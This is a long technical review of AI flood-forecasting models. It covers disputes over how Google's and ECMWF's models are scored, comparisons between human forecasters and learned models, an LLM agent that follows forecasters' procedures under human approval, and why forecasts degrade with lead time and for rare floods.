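This is a good argument against using the F1 score to measure how well the model predicts the size of floods, but a weaker argument about warnings. If a service warns whenever the model passes 700, a prediction of 790 sends people out of their houses and no flood comes. That is a false alarm, however accurate the predicted flow was. Such cases should also be uncommon on a river where the model is always wrong in the same direction. A model whose ten-year flood is 700 instead of 1,000 has underestimated most of the big floods in the record, so a near-perfect prediction of 790 would be unusual. The problem arises on rivers where the error changes from one flood to the next.

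The choice of rule depends on what the forecast is for. The model's own threshold suits a service that only needs to know whether a flow is unusually high for the river. Anyone who uses the flow itself, such as a dam operator or an engineer judging whether a river will overtop an embankment, needs the measured threshold. A dam operator who prepared for 750 cubic metres per second and received 1,050 would have to find room for an extra 26 million cubic metres of water in a day.

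Li and colleagues don't reject model-based thresholds outright, but they want developers who make claims about real floods to show how much their scores depend on those thresholds. When they changed only the threshold rule, F1 generally fell, except for the one-year flood. Google's researchers could have run the same check in 2024 with little effort.

The best reply on Google's side is that ungauged rivers have no measured threshold. Li and colleagues answer that confidence in ungauged basins has to come from tests in gauged ones, and that a model that does badly in gauged basins is unlikely to do well elsewhere. That is true, but both sides did test against measurements. They disagree about whether the test should also use the measured threshold. The tester should ignore it, as Google's researchers did, to find out how a warning service would perform on an ungauged river, but should use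 it to find out whether the model accurately predicts how much water is coming.

#### What happened at Straimont

A model's own flood thresholds can mislead even when its forecast is excellent. In January 2024 Storm Henk brought floods to Belgium. At Straimont, where the river drains 182 square kilometres, the flow peaked at 56.5 cubic metres per second, just over the five-year threshold of 55.1 based on measurements. ECMWF's AIFL predicted 55.5 a day ahead. But the model's own thresholds there are much too low, by about 30% for the twenty-year flood. Taccari and colleagues found that the observed peak counts as a twenty-year flood or worse by those thresholds. A service that relied on them would have issued, or come close to issuing, a twenty-year warning for a five-year flood. The model then predicted about 70 for the following day, when the river fell to 53. That would have been a false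 alarm at the five-year level under either set of thresholds.

Straimont is an unusually severe case. Across the test rivers, the model's ten- and twenty-year thresholds average about 90% of the measured ones, and only around 12% of basins have thresholds as low as two-thirds of the measured values. The hypothetical river above, at 70%, would be close to that group.

ECMWF's researchers also scored AIFL both ways on 2,003 rivers, for 2021 to 2024, and required the crossings to fall on the same day.

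| Return period | Recall, own thresholds | Recall, measured | Precision, own thresholds | Precision, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 39% | 50% | 85% | 42% |
| 2 years | 31% | 46% | 84% | 41% |
| 5 years | 14% | 35% | 86% | 37% |
| 10 years | 0% | 25% | 100% | 29% |

Changing the threshold turns a cautious system whose warnings are nearly always right into one that catches more floods but whose warnings are mostly wrong. The 100% in the bottom row means little because recall there is zero. For floods with return periods of twenty years or more, recall is zero under both rules.

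Taccari and colleagues concede that the high precision is partly an artifact. They explain that a model that overestimates flow will also have a high threshold, which it will rarely cross. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that AIFL's thresholds are on average lower than the measured ones, which ought to produce more warnings. The model may still overestimate flow on some rivers. They still defend the model's own thresholds for day-to-day use because forecasters issue warnings that way, but they advise against treating the predicted peaks as real flows without correction.

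A model's own threshold is also hard to set well in practice, because it needs a long run of past flows, which should use the same kind of weather data as the live forecasts. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) gives no thresholds for its learned reforecasts, because fitting the curve would require a long archive of them. AIFL's thresholds come from a run on reanalysis while its forecasts use predicted weather, which may explain part of the mismatch at Straimont.

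Some researchers avoid the choice by giving every model the same thresholds. *Hapi* (2026), which tests a learned model across the United States, applies the published GloFAS thresholds to every model and to the reference flows. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the reference flows are GloFAS's own reconstruction of the past, so a high score means agreement with GloFAS and not necessarily with actual river flows.

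None of these thresholds marks the point at which homes flood. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* notes that a flow with a long return period is rare for that river but does not always cause flooding. Where a town has strong embankments, even a perfect score on ten-year flows would not show whether a system can predict when the town will flood.

### Two days or the same day

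The 2024 study gives no reason for accepting a timing error of two days. Under a same-day rule, a prediction that is one day off counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed flood.

Counting a warning as a hit only if it came on the same day as the flood more than halved the median F1 for five-year floods, even with the model's own thresholds unchanged. When a river has about as many warnings as floods, F1 is roughly the share of floods caught, so on a typical river more than half of the original hits must have been off by a day or two.

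Li and colleagues point out that they were scoring nowcasts. Nobody can prepare for a flood if the estimate shows it two days after it came. This is a strong objection to accepting late warnings, but it has less force for early ones, since people who move their cattle two days too soon lose some time but keep the cattle. Both the original rule and the stricter one treat early and late warnings alike.

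The case against same-day scoring is that the data are too coarse for it. Both flows are daily averages, so a river's rise around midnight can easily be assigned to the wrong date. Time zones make this worse because weather datasets usually divide days by Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while many gauges use the local calendar. In eastern Australia, ten hours ahead of UTC, a storm at 4 p.m. UTC on Monday occurs at 2 a.m. local time on Tuesday, so the rain is counted in Monday's weather and the flood in Tuesday's flow. Taccari and colleagues considered shifting the flow records to match but decided against it because interpolating between days would flatten the peaks. Instead, they gave their network each station's offset from UTC as an input so that it could learn the correction.

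They also applied the same-day rule to their own model, AIFL, which did less badly than Google's. With measured thresholds, AIFL caught 35% of five-year floods, and 37% of its warnings were right. The comparison isn't fair to Google's model, because AIFL had trained on earlier years from the same rivers. But the result suggests that the same-day rule alone doesn't force a daily model to score very poorly.

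A one-day window would allow for the midnight and time-zone problems without counting a forecast that is two days late as correct. Li and colleagues report results for windows of two days and zero days, the two extremes under debate. Varying the window by river would be better still, because two days hardly matter on a large river that stays high for three weeks, but a flood on a steep stream may be over in one day.

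### Fifty- and hundred-year floods

Google's study, whose title refers to "extreme floods", tested its model on floods no rarer than a ten-year flood. Li and colleagues consider that hardly extreme, so they added 50- and 100-year floods. Only about 260 of the 5,065 basins have a 100-year flood on record, so a separate score for each basin would be mostly noise. They instead pooled the floods and warnings from all basins and calculated a single global recall and precision.

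| Return period | Recall, Google's rules | Precision, Google's rules | Recall, strict rules | Precision, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50 years | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 years | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Under the strict rules, which combine measured thresholds with same-day timing, error rates exceed 90%, a level Li and colleagues call "alarmingly high" in their abstract. The results under Google's own rules are less extreme but harder to dismiss, because time zones and bias cannot explain them. Even with a two-day window and the model's own thresholds, version 1 missed about two-thirds of ten-year floods and 86% of hundred-year floods.

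The strict figures, especially the 1% precision, need careful interpretation. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of warnings per real flood. Under Google's rules this ratio is close to one at every return period, because a model exceeds its own threshold for, say, a 50-year flood about as often as the river exceeds the measured one. Under the strict rules it is about 0.9 for ten-year floods, 2.5 for 50-year floods and 6 for 100-year floods. The ratio can rise that far above one only if the model greatly overestimates flow on some rivers.

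Pooling lets those rivers dominate. Suppose the 260 basins had one 100-year flood each. A recall of 6% means about 16 hits, and a precision of 1% then means about 1,600 warnings. If the model ran high enough on 50 rivers, 1% of the basins, to cross the threshold 30 times on each, those rivers would account for 1,500 of the warnings. The paper does not show how the false alarms are spread, so this is only a possibility. But a service with a flow record would spot such a river at once and correct the bias before warning anybody. On an ungauged river, the service would use the model's own threshold, which corrects the bias automatically. Few services would therefore use the model in the way that produced the 1% precision.

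This objection applies less to recall, which is too low for the small sample to explain. There were 16 hits out of 260, and chance could have made that 10 or 25, but even 25 would be under 10%.

The hundred-year thresholds are unreliable. A record of average length, 27 years, has a $1 - 0.99^{27}$, or 24%, chance of containing a hundred-year flood, yet only about 5% of the basins have one. This is probably because hydrologists fit the threshold to the same record they search for floods. A very large flood raises the threshold and may then fall just below it. Whether a flood counts as a hundred-year event therefore depends partly on the fit, and a difference of a few per cent in flow can turn a model's hit into a miss.

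Li and colleagues argue that rarer floods matter for warnings because the size of a flood determines whom to evacuate first and which hospitals or power stations to protect. Google's choice could be defended on the grounds that many aid agencies and governments have early action protocols, which release money and help once a forecast passes an agreed level, and these levels are often low. Once a ten-year warning has gone out, it may make little difference whether the flood is a 20-year or a 50-year one. Li and colleagues reply that protocols in Zambia and parts of Europe use 20-year thresholds.

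That reply is convincing for large floods, but it leaves out the share of 100-year floods that came with at least a 10-year warning, which would help settle the matter. Neither Google's study nor the re-scoring reports this figure. When a model predicts a 30-year flood and a 100-year flood is coming, the bottom row counts a miss, even though people still get a warning. The missing figure would show how often towns were warned of a smaller flood rather than not warned at all.

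Unreliable warnings can still be informative. The chance that a ten-year flood begins on a random day is about 1 in 3,650. After a warning from version 1, it is about 1 in 14, even under the strict rules. Households would be right to resent about thirteen false evacuations for every real flood, but the same warnings might usefully prompt a duty officer to check the river.

### The choice of GloFAS as the rival

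Li and colleagues found that Google's model beat GloFAS under both ways of setting thresholds, so the main comparison in the 2024 study holds. But they argue that it proves little. GloFAS gives broad guidance across borders, and many national services use it as a second opinion beside models tuned to their own rivers, which often do better than any global model. Li and colleagues write that Google's researchers "appear to have exploited the poor performance of GloFAS" to call their own model reliable in the same regions.

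The criticism of using GloFAS as the benchmark is overstated. GloFAS was the obvious comparison for a global model, and much of the world's at-risk population has no locally tuned model to compare against. But the underlying point is sound, because a model can outperform the only alternative and still be wrong too often to act on.

They propose tiered comparisons with global, continental and locally tuned models, and name GEOGLOWS and the Hillslope Link Model, an American regional system, as candidates for the middle tier. They did not run these comparisons. Their fourth objection is that evidence is missing, and they give no score showing that version 1 would do worse than a local model anywhere. Two months later, Cohen and colleagues included GEOGLOWS in their test of version 2, but no locally tuned model.

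ECMWF has since provided another model to compare with Google's, called AIFL. On 1,218 gauges that the two datasets share, Taccari and colleagues found a median NSE of 0.62 for version 1 of Google's model and 0.52 for AIFL. By modified KGE, AIFL did better at 43% of the gauges, and at 55% of those with basins under 1,000 square kilometres. So a fairly simple network with a single source of weather data comes close to Google's and beats it on many small rivers. These scores cover the whole flow record, so they are weak evidence of which model would give better flood warnings.

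### How far the re-scoring reaches

The re-scoring covers only nowcasts from version 1, so it provides no direct evidence about version 2. Li and colleagues expect forecasts at longer lead times to be less accurate. They are almost certainly right, because the weather forecast adds its own errors.

The pooled figures also include every basin with data, without the check that Google's Flood Hub applies before it shows a location to the public. If the check works, public warnings should be better than these figures suggest, but nobody has shown by how much. Flood Hub's wider view carries a notice that some gauges "may be more accurate than others", but a mayor cannot tell from this how often warnings for a particular town are wrong.

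Li and colleagues worry that people in poorer countries will rely on bad forecasts, or ignore warnings after too many false alarms. They infer this from the scores and describe no case in which a Flood Hub forecast misled anyone. It would be worth asking local officials, who would know of any such cases because the site has been issuing forecasts for years.

Li and colleagues thank Google's researchers for comments that improved an early draft, but the researchers do not appear to have published a reply. The version 2 preprint has no flood scores and does not address the criticism. An outside group could adapt the public re-scoring code to the version 2 outputs and count how many ten-year floods the current model misses.

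## The case for keeping human forecasters in charge

Google's researchers and their critics disagree about what a model predicts without human correction, but in most flood services a forecaster corrects the model. Some hydrologists consider learned models useful tools but want human forecasters to keep making the forecast. Their best evidence comes from California and Nevada, where professional forecasters outperformed learned models that had better rainfall data. However, a neural network developed in Minnesota overtook forecasters after the first 12 to 18 hours.

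### What forecasters notice

At SERFC, the US river forecast centre for the Southeast, weather specialists evaluate the available models and choose the rainfall that goes into the river model, according to its slides for South Carolina's stormwater managers (SERFC, 2026). The centre also models reservoirs, including 12 in the Santee basin, and relies on partnerships with hydropower companies and the US Army Corps of Engineers.

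Each of these steps gives a person the chance to catch an error. If debris jams a gauge at two metres while the river is still rising, a model that takes in live readings would start from two metres and forecast too little water, but a forecaster who sees the next gauge upstream rising would ignore the reading. Forecasters may also learn that a weather model tends to predict too little rain over a particular mountain range, and raise its totals. And when a dam operator phones to say that the gates will open at midnight, forecasters can add that water to the forecast even if no rain has fallen on the river.

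Pagano, Pappenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting*, thought that short-range flood forecasts would be harder to automate than other river forecasts because forecasters have to work with meteorologists and water system operators, and because human effects on rivers are difficult to model. Automation had gone further in flash-flood forecasting, which needs a very fast response, and in long-range prediction. Fleming (2021) later judged a machine-learning system fit for adoption by the US Natural Resources Conservation Service, which forecasts seasonal water supply. The system trains and runs automatically under human supervision, but an agency predicting the spring's total runoff has time to question an odd result.

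None of this proves that only a person can do the work. A program can compare a gauge with its neighbours, and a dam operator can send release plans to a computer as easily as to a forecaster. The LSTM in *Everything everywhere all at once* (2026) keeps running when live flow readings are missing, but a missing reading is easier to detect than a gauge stuck at a believable level or a release that nobody entered into the system.

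### The test in California and Nevada

*The value of forecasters in the loop in real time flood forecasting* compared learned models' predictions with the California Nevada River Forecast Center's operational river-level forecasts for 50 locations between 2012 and 2022, with lead times of 1 to 96 hours. Most earlier studies had compared learned models with simulations of the past. Those simpler simulations may lack local detail or run in daily steps, as Eos points out, so outperforming them can make a learned model look better than it is.

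The centre did better on both general forecasts and flood alerts. Eos reported that the learned models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly as lead times grew. According to the study's abstract, the forecasters "consistently" did better at lead times up to 96 hours, which presumably describes the overall pattern.

The researchers gave the learned models a large advantage by supplying them with the rainfall that actually fell, while the forecasters relied on weather forecasts with known biases. If a forecast predicted 60 millimetres and 100 fell, the models started from 100 and the forecasters from 60. The forecasters' predictions were still better overall.

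This is strong evidence against the AI models on those rivers. Bad rainfall forecasts cannot explain their errors, so the weakness must lie in how they turned rain into river flow, or in something missing from their inputs, such as dam releases. The result is weaker evidence for the value of human forecasters, because the winning forecasts combined their work with the centre's conventional river models. If the conventional models were already ahead before anyone adjusted them, the forecasters deserve only part of the credit. Running those models without the forecasters' changes would show how much the changes helped.

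The researchers also refer to the "irreplaceable value of human expertise", a stronger claim than a comparison with one set of learned models can support. The comparison covered 50 locations, but the centre issues daily forecasts for nearly 200, according to *Novel Approaches to Improving Operational Flood and Water Supply Forecasting* (Lewis, Dixon and colleagues, 2024). The result therefore depends partly on how typical the 50 are.

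The study's researchers are not hostile to machine learning. One of them, Valeriy Ivanov, also worked on a machine-learning tool that corrects the US national flood model's predictions, and AGU's *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* (2025) reports large gains from it.

### The Minnesota network

Hydrologists know that a basin stores water on several time scales. Rain can run off a wet hillside within hours, soil moisture builds up over weeks, and snow that falls in December may not reach the river until April. Computer scientists and hydrologists at the University of Minnesota built a network around this existing knowledge, an approach they call knowledge-guided machine learning.

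The network has two parts. The first uses three LSTMs, one each for fast, medium and slow changes, to process six months of rain, temperature and measured river flow in six-hour steps. A small network merges their final memories into a description of the basin's present state. The second part predicts the flow from that state and the coming week's weather. When new measurements arrive, the first part runs again, so nobody has to correct the state by hand. The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) presents this as the main practical benefit, because manual adjustment is laborious and hard to scale up in an emergency, when many rivers rise at once.

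*Knowledge-guided machine learning for operational flood forecasting* (*Water Resources Research*, 2025) compares a neural network with the official flood forecasts of the US National Weather Service, which experts make by adjusting a physics-based model. The experts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours after issuing a forecast, and the network was significantly more accurate after that.

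A companion paper by Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues (2024), *Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems*, shows where the network's skill comes from. It compares the network with the Weather Service's physics-based model, here without forecaster corrections, on 14 basins in the north-central United States, generally for 2012 to 2019. The physics-based model scored very badly on four of the rivers, so the table also gives the average NSE with those four separated out.

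| Model | All 14 basins | Four worst for the physics-based model | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary LSTM, same inputs | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LSTM that also uses measured flow | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Minnesota network | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The last column leaves out the physics-based model's four worst rivers. Doing that always makes a model look better, but the results are still informative. On the remaining ten rivers, the physics-based model beat an ordinary LSTM with the same inputs, and the Minnesota network's lead shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The physics-based model also appears to have been only lightly tuned. A forecaster who knew the region would presumably not have trusted it on the four excluded rivers, so the 0.53 is weak evidence of how well forecasters do.

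About two-thirds of the Minnesota network's gain over the ordinary LSTM comes from using measured flow. Live gauge readings are therefore valuable to a learned model, but relying on them makes it vulnerable to jammed gauges, which forecasters are good at spotting.

The network could extend a forecasting service to more rivers. Some communities fund a gauge for only a year or two, while conventional models often need at least five years of records to forecast reliably. Ghosh and colleagues trained the network first on flows simulated by the physics-based model and then on two years of real measurements. Its median NSE was 0.81, compared with 0.68 without the simulated flows and 0.83 with ten years of measurements.

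### Why the two comparisons disagree

In California and Nevada, the learned models performed better at first and the forecasters performed better later, while in the Minnesota study the opposite was true. Several differences could explain this.

The time step may matter most at the shortest lead times. The best guess for an hour ahead is usually close to the river's present level, so a model that starts from the latest reading is hard to beat. The Minnesota network works in six-hour steps, so 18 hours is only three steps. A forecaster can use a reading taken a few minutes ago and see that the water is rising faster than expected.

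The rainfall data could account for the Minnesota result at longer lead times. Ghosh and colleagues appear to have used recorded weather for the week being predicted instead of archived weather forecasts. If the 2025 comparison did the same, the network had the actual rainfall, while the forecasters had only a forecast of it. This advantage grows with lead time, so it would produce the pattern the researchers found. But it can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement, because the learned models in California also had the actual rainfall and still performed worse.

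The rivers also differ. The Minnesota network's advantage over an LSTM that also uses measured flow was largest in cold and dry basins, where much of the rain and snow stays in the ground or the snowpack. The advantage was 0.16 in NSE in one basin where only 15% of the precipitation reached the river, but no more than 0.03 in two basins where 33% and 47% did. A network designed to track stored water helps less where heavy storms run quickly off steep, wet slopes, as in much of northern California. The forecasters also worked at different centres with different river models, and the California centre's may have been better.

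The easiest way to narrow this down would be to run the Minnesota network on the 50 California and Nevada locations and the California study's models on the north-central basins. A fuller test would compare the conventional and learned models, each with and without a forecaster, on the same rivers and dates. All four forecasts would need to use the same archived rainfall forecast and only the gauge readings available at the time. The researchers should count hits, misses and false alarms at each lead time, because a model can have a low average error and still miss a flood. The forecasters would also have to work without knowing the outcome, which probably means running the test live through several flood seasons.

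The combination of a learned model and a forecaster is the most interesting of the four, but neither study tested it. The Minnesota team itself wants forecasters to use its network.

### In the loop or over the loop

A forecaster can be in the loop, working on every forecast, or over the loop, only supervising. The choice matters most when the forecaster is overloaded, because forecasts are then late if the forecaster is in the loop, and wrong ones may reach the public if the forecaster is over it.

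At large scale, it is more practical for forecasters to supervise automated forecasts than to work on each one. The California centre's forecasters cover nearly 200 locations a day, while Google's expert layer has close to 250,000 forecast points. Putting a forecaster in the loop for every point would take about 1,250 centres of that size. Countries without forecasters can't hire them quickly because training takes years. The California result offers little help to a town with neither a forecaster nor a locally tuned model, because the town lacks the system that performed best there.

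But supervising automated forecasts is a different job from making them. Pagano and colleagues warned that automation changes how people behave, sometimes for the worse, and that people may misjudge the quality of automated guidance. A supervisor who has watched a system run smoothly through two quiet winters may be slow to overrule it when it goes wrong. Forecasters who no longer make forecasts also get less practice. The California result came from forecasters who made forecasts every day, so it supports keeping forecasters in the loop but doesn't show that they would do as well if they only supervised.

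### Learned models inside the forecaster's own software

Some services already give their forecasters machine-learning models as one source among several. *Operational use of the NASA SPoRT Machine Learning Hydrologic Forecasts* (Welch, Macneil and colleagues, 2024) describes work by NASA and the Weather Service's river forecast centres on using forecasts from an LSTM trained on soil moisture.

The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute connected Google's open-source model to the Delft-FEWS platform. Such an adapter passes weather data from the platform to the model and returns the predicted flows. Forecasters can view the AI forecast in the software they already use, next to their other models and the gauge readings. If it disagrees with the conventional model, they have a reason to check the rainfall or the gauge again.

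In their account of the trial, Nearing and Cohen compare the learned model only with other models. They don't compare its forecasts with those the institute's forecasters would issue after making their own corrections. In California, learned models did worse in that comparison. They also don't show whether Czech forecasters made better forecasts once they had the learned ones as well. The institute could find out by recording each forecaster's prediction before and after seeing the learned one. Google's model predicts daily averages, so on a small river forecasters would still need another source for the hour and height of the peak.

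### AI agents that follow forecasters' procedures

Another approach is to write down what forecasters do and have an AI agent follow it. In *Community HydroAgent*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They argue that forecasters' judgment is hard to check or pass on because much of it is never written down. Their system stores each procedure as a "skill", a file that lists the instructions, the tools the agent may use and the output it must produce. The language model interprets the situation, but separate programs do all the river calculations.

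A forecaster describes the coming storm, and a program scores past floods for similarity on a 13-point scale. Total rainfall counts for up to three points, and five other features, such as the wetness of the ground and the starting flow, count for up to two each. Working forecasters on the team set the weights. The language model then studies the five closest matches and estimates ranges for the flood's peak and total volume. The procedure rejects physically implausible answers, such as a peak below the river's present flow.

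The system then stops until a person approves the estimate. After approval, a program runs a conventional river model with five sets of parameters, each tuned to floods of a different size, and uses the agent's ranges to choose among them. The system stops for approval again after this choice and once more before it issues a warning.

For a flood in March 2022 on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the agent estimated a peak of 220 to 330 cubic metres per second, and the river peaked at 294. The estimate led the program to switch parameter sets, which cut the error in the predicted peak from 15% to 1%.

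The results over 14 floods from 2020 to 2024 are more mixed. The agent's range contained the real peak, or missed it by no more than 5%, in 10 of them. Switching parameter sets improved the forecast's KGE in five floods, left it unchanged in six and lowered it in three small floods that the agent had overestimated. Having the language model narrow the ranges did help, raising the median KGE from 0.66 to between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on which language model was used. On the Smith River in California, the agent's range for the peak was right in only 12 of 21 floods.

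These tests leave out much of what forecasters do. The researchers took each storm's rainfall from historical records, so the agent never had to deal with a bad rainfall forecast. They chose the South Yamhill partly because it has no major reservoir regulation, so there were no unexpected releases. The scores measure the agent's estimates, not the reviewers' decisions, so nobody knows how often a person at one of the three review stops would have caught the overestimated small floods. A reviewer who approves nearly everything is in practice only monitoring the system, even if it formally requires human approval.

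The agent's largest failure in the cross-validation was the South Yamhill flood of February 1996. The river peaked at 1,326 cubic metres per second, nearly twice the next highest flood in the archive, and the agent forecast a far lower peak because it had no similar case to use. A forecaster with the same archive would have had the same problem before the storm. Once the river was rising, either a forecaster or a later update from the system could have corrected the estimate from gauge readings, but with less time left to warn people.

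## Why forecasts get worse with lead time and in rare floods

The AI agent missed the 1996 flood on the South Yamhill because its archive contained no flood that large. Learned river models have the same problem with rare floods. At longer lead times they also depend on a weather forecast that may be wrong, and dams, failed gauges and mismatched training data add errors. Better data or a different network can reduce some of these errors, but others would remain even if the river model were perfect.

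### Rain that has not fallen yet

Saint-Fleur, Gaume and colleagues (2026), in *Testing discharge assimilation strategies to enhance short-range AI-based operational rainfall–runoff forecasts*, compared daily rain and flow in 531 American basins and found that flow correlated most strongly with rain from one to three days earlier. On rivers like these, a forecast for tomorrow depends partly on rain that has already fallen, but a forecast for the fifth day depends mostly on predicted rain. On large, slow rivers, forecasts come to depend mostly on predicted rain at longer lead times.

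Taccari and colleagues tested how much skill ECMWF's model, AIFL, loses as lead time grows. They kept the trained network fixed and fed it weather forecasts with longer and longer lead times. The median modified KGE fell from 0.66 with one-day-ahead weather, the model's headline score, to 0.22 with ten-day-ahead weather. After day five the median NSE was below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average flow. Almost all of the loss was in correlation. The predicted flows kept a realistic average and range, but the high flows came on the wrong days.

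The study appears to have replaced the weather data for the whole 180-day input, including days that would already have passed when a real forecast was issued. A live service would have better data for those days, so it would probably lose less skill. Google's version 2, for example, still had a median NSE of 0.64 at day seven on gauged rivers.

Storm Henk shows how quickly a new rain forecast can change a flood forecast. On 27 December 2023, a week before the river at Straimont peaked, AIFL missed the coming flood because ECMWF's weather forecast had far too little rain over the basin. Six days before the peak, the same river model forecast a clear flood, with early estimates near 50 cubic metres per second, compared with the 56.5 observed.

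Physics-based models also lose skill at longer lead times. In *INUNDA*, Li (2026) ran one on the July 2025 flash flood in central Texas with 18 different rain forecasts, and its skill improved steadily as the crest got closer.

Only better weather forecasts can solve the problem of accuracy falling with lead time. In the meantime, services can estimate the uncertainty by running the river model on an ensemble of slightly different weather forecasts and counting how many produce a flood. This works only if the spread of the ensemble matches the actual uncertainty. The measured flow should fall outside the middle 80% of the forecasts about one time in five, but Saint-Fleur and colleagues found that it did so more often on French rivers. The weather ensembles were partly responsible, but the problem was worse with the LSTM than with a simpler network, so the LSTM probably also made the spread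 too narrow.

Using weather ensembles also changed which model looked best. On the American rivers, the LSTM beat the simpler network at lead times beyond two days when both received the rain that actually fell, but this advantage disappeared with ensembles. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the simpler network also received recent flow readings and the LSTM did not. Still, this result is a good reason not to choose a river model from tests that use actual rain, as most hydrologists' tests do.

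### From reanalysis to live forecasts

Most learned river models have the mismatch that Konold and Schulz criticised in version 2's training data, because they learn from reanalysis but run on weather forecasts with different errors. Suppose a reanalysis shows 120 millimetres of rain on a mountain range whenever 100 fall. A network trained on it learns to associate 120 millimetres with the flood that 100 caused. If a live forecast then correctly predicts 100 millimetres, the network will predict too little water.

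Taccari and colleagues measured the gap between rainfall in ECMWF's reanalysis and in its one-day forecasts for 2,003 river basins. They used the Wasserstein distance, here the average amount by which the wet-day rain totals in one source would have to shift to match those in the other. The median gap was 4.5% of average wet-day rain, but it exceeded 11.9% in a tenth of the basins and reached 64% in the worst one. Large gaps were more common in Africa and South America than in Europe or North America, so this problem is worst in some of the places that most need a global forecast.

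AIFL was trained in two stages to deal with the differences between reanalysis and forecast data. The network first learned from reanalysis for 1980 to 2019 on 18,588 rivers. It was then fine-tuned, meaning trained further in smaller steps, on ECMWF's one-day forecasts for 2016 to 2019, using the 2,010 rivers with suitable records.

The two-stage network had a median KGE of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a network trained only on the forecasts and 0.604 for one trained on a random mixture of both sources. Repeating the whole two-stage training with different random starting points gave scores from 0.660 to 0.674, so the advantage over training on forecasts alone is small but consistent.

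Fine-tuning greatly improved forecasts on some rivers and made them worse on others. It raised mean KGE from 0.21 after the first stage to 0.44, but the median barely changed. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, the first-stage network kept predicting too much water, and fine-tuning corrected it. But KGE fell by more than 0.1 on 23% of rivers and rose by more than 0.1 on only 18%. Taccari and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which understates drops of that size. A service with its own flow record could run both versions and keep the better one, but an ungauged river has no record for comparing them.

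Fine-tuning on one-day forecasts cannot teach the network how weather errors grow by day five, a problem the researchers leave for later work. ECMWF also upgrades its weather model from time to time, so corrections learned from the 2016 to 2019 forecasts may go out of date.

### Forecasts that smooth out extremes

Suppose a storm has an equal chance of dropping 100 millimetres of rain on a basin or missing it. A forecast of 100 millimetres is either exactly right or off by 100, so its average squared error is 5,000. A forecast of 50 is always off by 50, so its squared error is 2,500. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict 50 millimetres, an amount that will not fall in either case.

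This is why the flows predicted by Google's version 2 varied less after Cohen and colleagues added GraphCast's forecasts. The smoothing increases with lead time because the uncertainty does. AIFL used ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and at long lead times its predictions kept their variability but became less correlated with observed flows. Users may therefore be choosing between AI weather forecasts that lead to underestimated floods and physics-based ones that lead to floods predicted on the wrong day.

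The usual score favours the smooth forecast. If a forecast has the right average flow, its NSE depends only on its correlation with the river, $r$, and the ratio of its standard deviation to the river's, $\alpha$:

$$\text{NSE} = 2\alpha r - \alpha^2$$

For a given correlation $r$ between forecast and observed flow, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is highest when $\alpha$, the ratio of the forecast's variability to the river's, equals $r$. With a correlation of 0.8, an unbiased forecast that varies as much as the river scores 0.60, while one with only 80% of the river's variability scores 0.64. A developer who picks the model with the best NSE will therefore tend to pick one that understates floods.

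Training the river model on squared error has a similar effect. Taccari and colleagues attribute AIFL's underestimated peaks to it, and these low peaks also lower the flood thresholds calculated from the model's own flows. Yet Saint-Fleur and colleagues found that networks trained this way did better on high flows than on low ones. These findings are compatible because squared error gives large flows the most weight, so the network learns more about them but still underestimates peaks when their height is uncertain.

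A flood threshold taken from the model's own run on past weather does not correct this bias, because it will be too high for smoothed seven-day forecasts. Setting a separate threshold for each lead time would require a long archive of reforecasts. Alternatively, a service could warn when the chance of a flood passes some level, such as 20%, rather than when the average prediction crosses the threshold. Version 2's probability distribution would allow this but has not yet been tested.

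### Floods larger than the training record

In the paper on AIFL by Taccari and colleagues, about 15% of the model's warnings for floods with return periods of up to five years were false, even with the model's own thresholds. This contradicts their announcement on ECMWF's website, in which they reported "zero false alarms across all return periods up to 50 years". With the same thresholds, the model issued no warnings for floods with return periods of ten years or more, so it had no false alarms but also detected no floods. With thresholds from measured flows, all of its warnings for 50-year floods were false.

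A lack of floods in the test cannot explain the missing warnings, because almost four years on 2,003 rivers should include roughly 750 ten-year floods and 150 fifty-year floods. But the zeros in the results may not mean that AIFL missed all of them. One row shows no floods detected but 12% of warnings correct, which is impossible if both figures come from one count. The figures may be medians over rivers, in which case a zero means only that AIFL detected no floods on at least half of the rivers.

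The paper's conclusion states that AIFL detects about half of frequent floods and a third of 50-year floods, but the detailed results show a detection rate of zero for 50-year floods under both sets of thresholds. The one-third figure appears to be the result for five-year floods with measured thresholds. The conclusion also combines the recall from the measured thresholds with the high precision from the model's own thresholds, although no single way of issuing warnings achieved both.

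#### The ceiling on an LSTM's output

Rare floods are hard to learn because there are so few examples, but an LSTM also has a hard upper limit on the flow it can predict. Before the network uses a memory cell, it passes the cell's value through a function called tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output gate can only shrink the result, $h_i$. In the usual design, the predicted flow is a weighted sum of these results, so

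$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i h_i \;<\; b + \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ are fixed after training, so the prediction cannot exceed the limit on the right, however much rain falls.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs with 64 memory cells on 196 Swiss basins and calculated the highest flow they could predict. The limit was 73 millimetres a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole basin so that rivers of different sizes can be compared. The training data included 66 days above that limit, one of them at 183 millimetres. The networks otherwise performed well, with a median NSE of 0.84.

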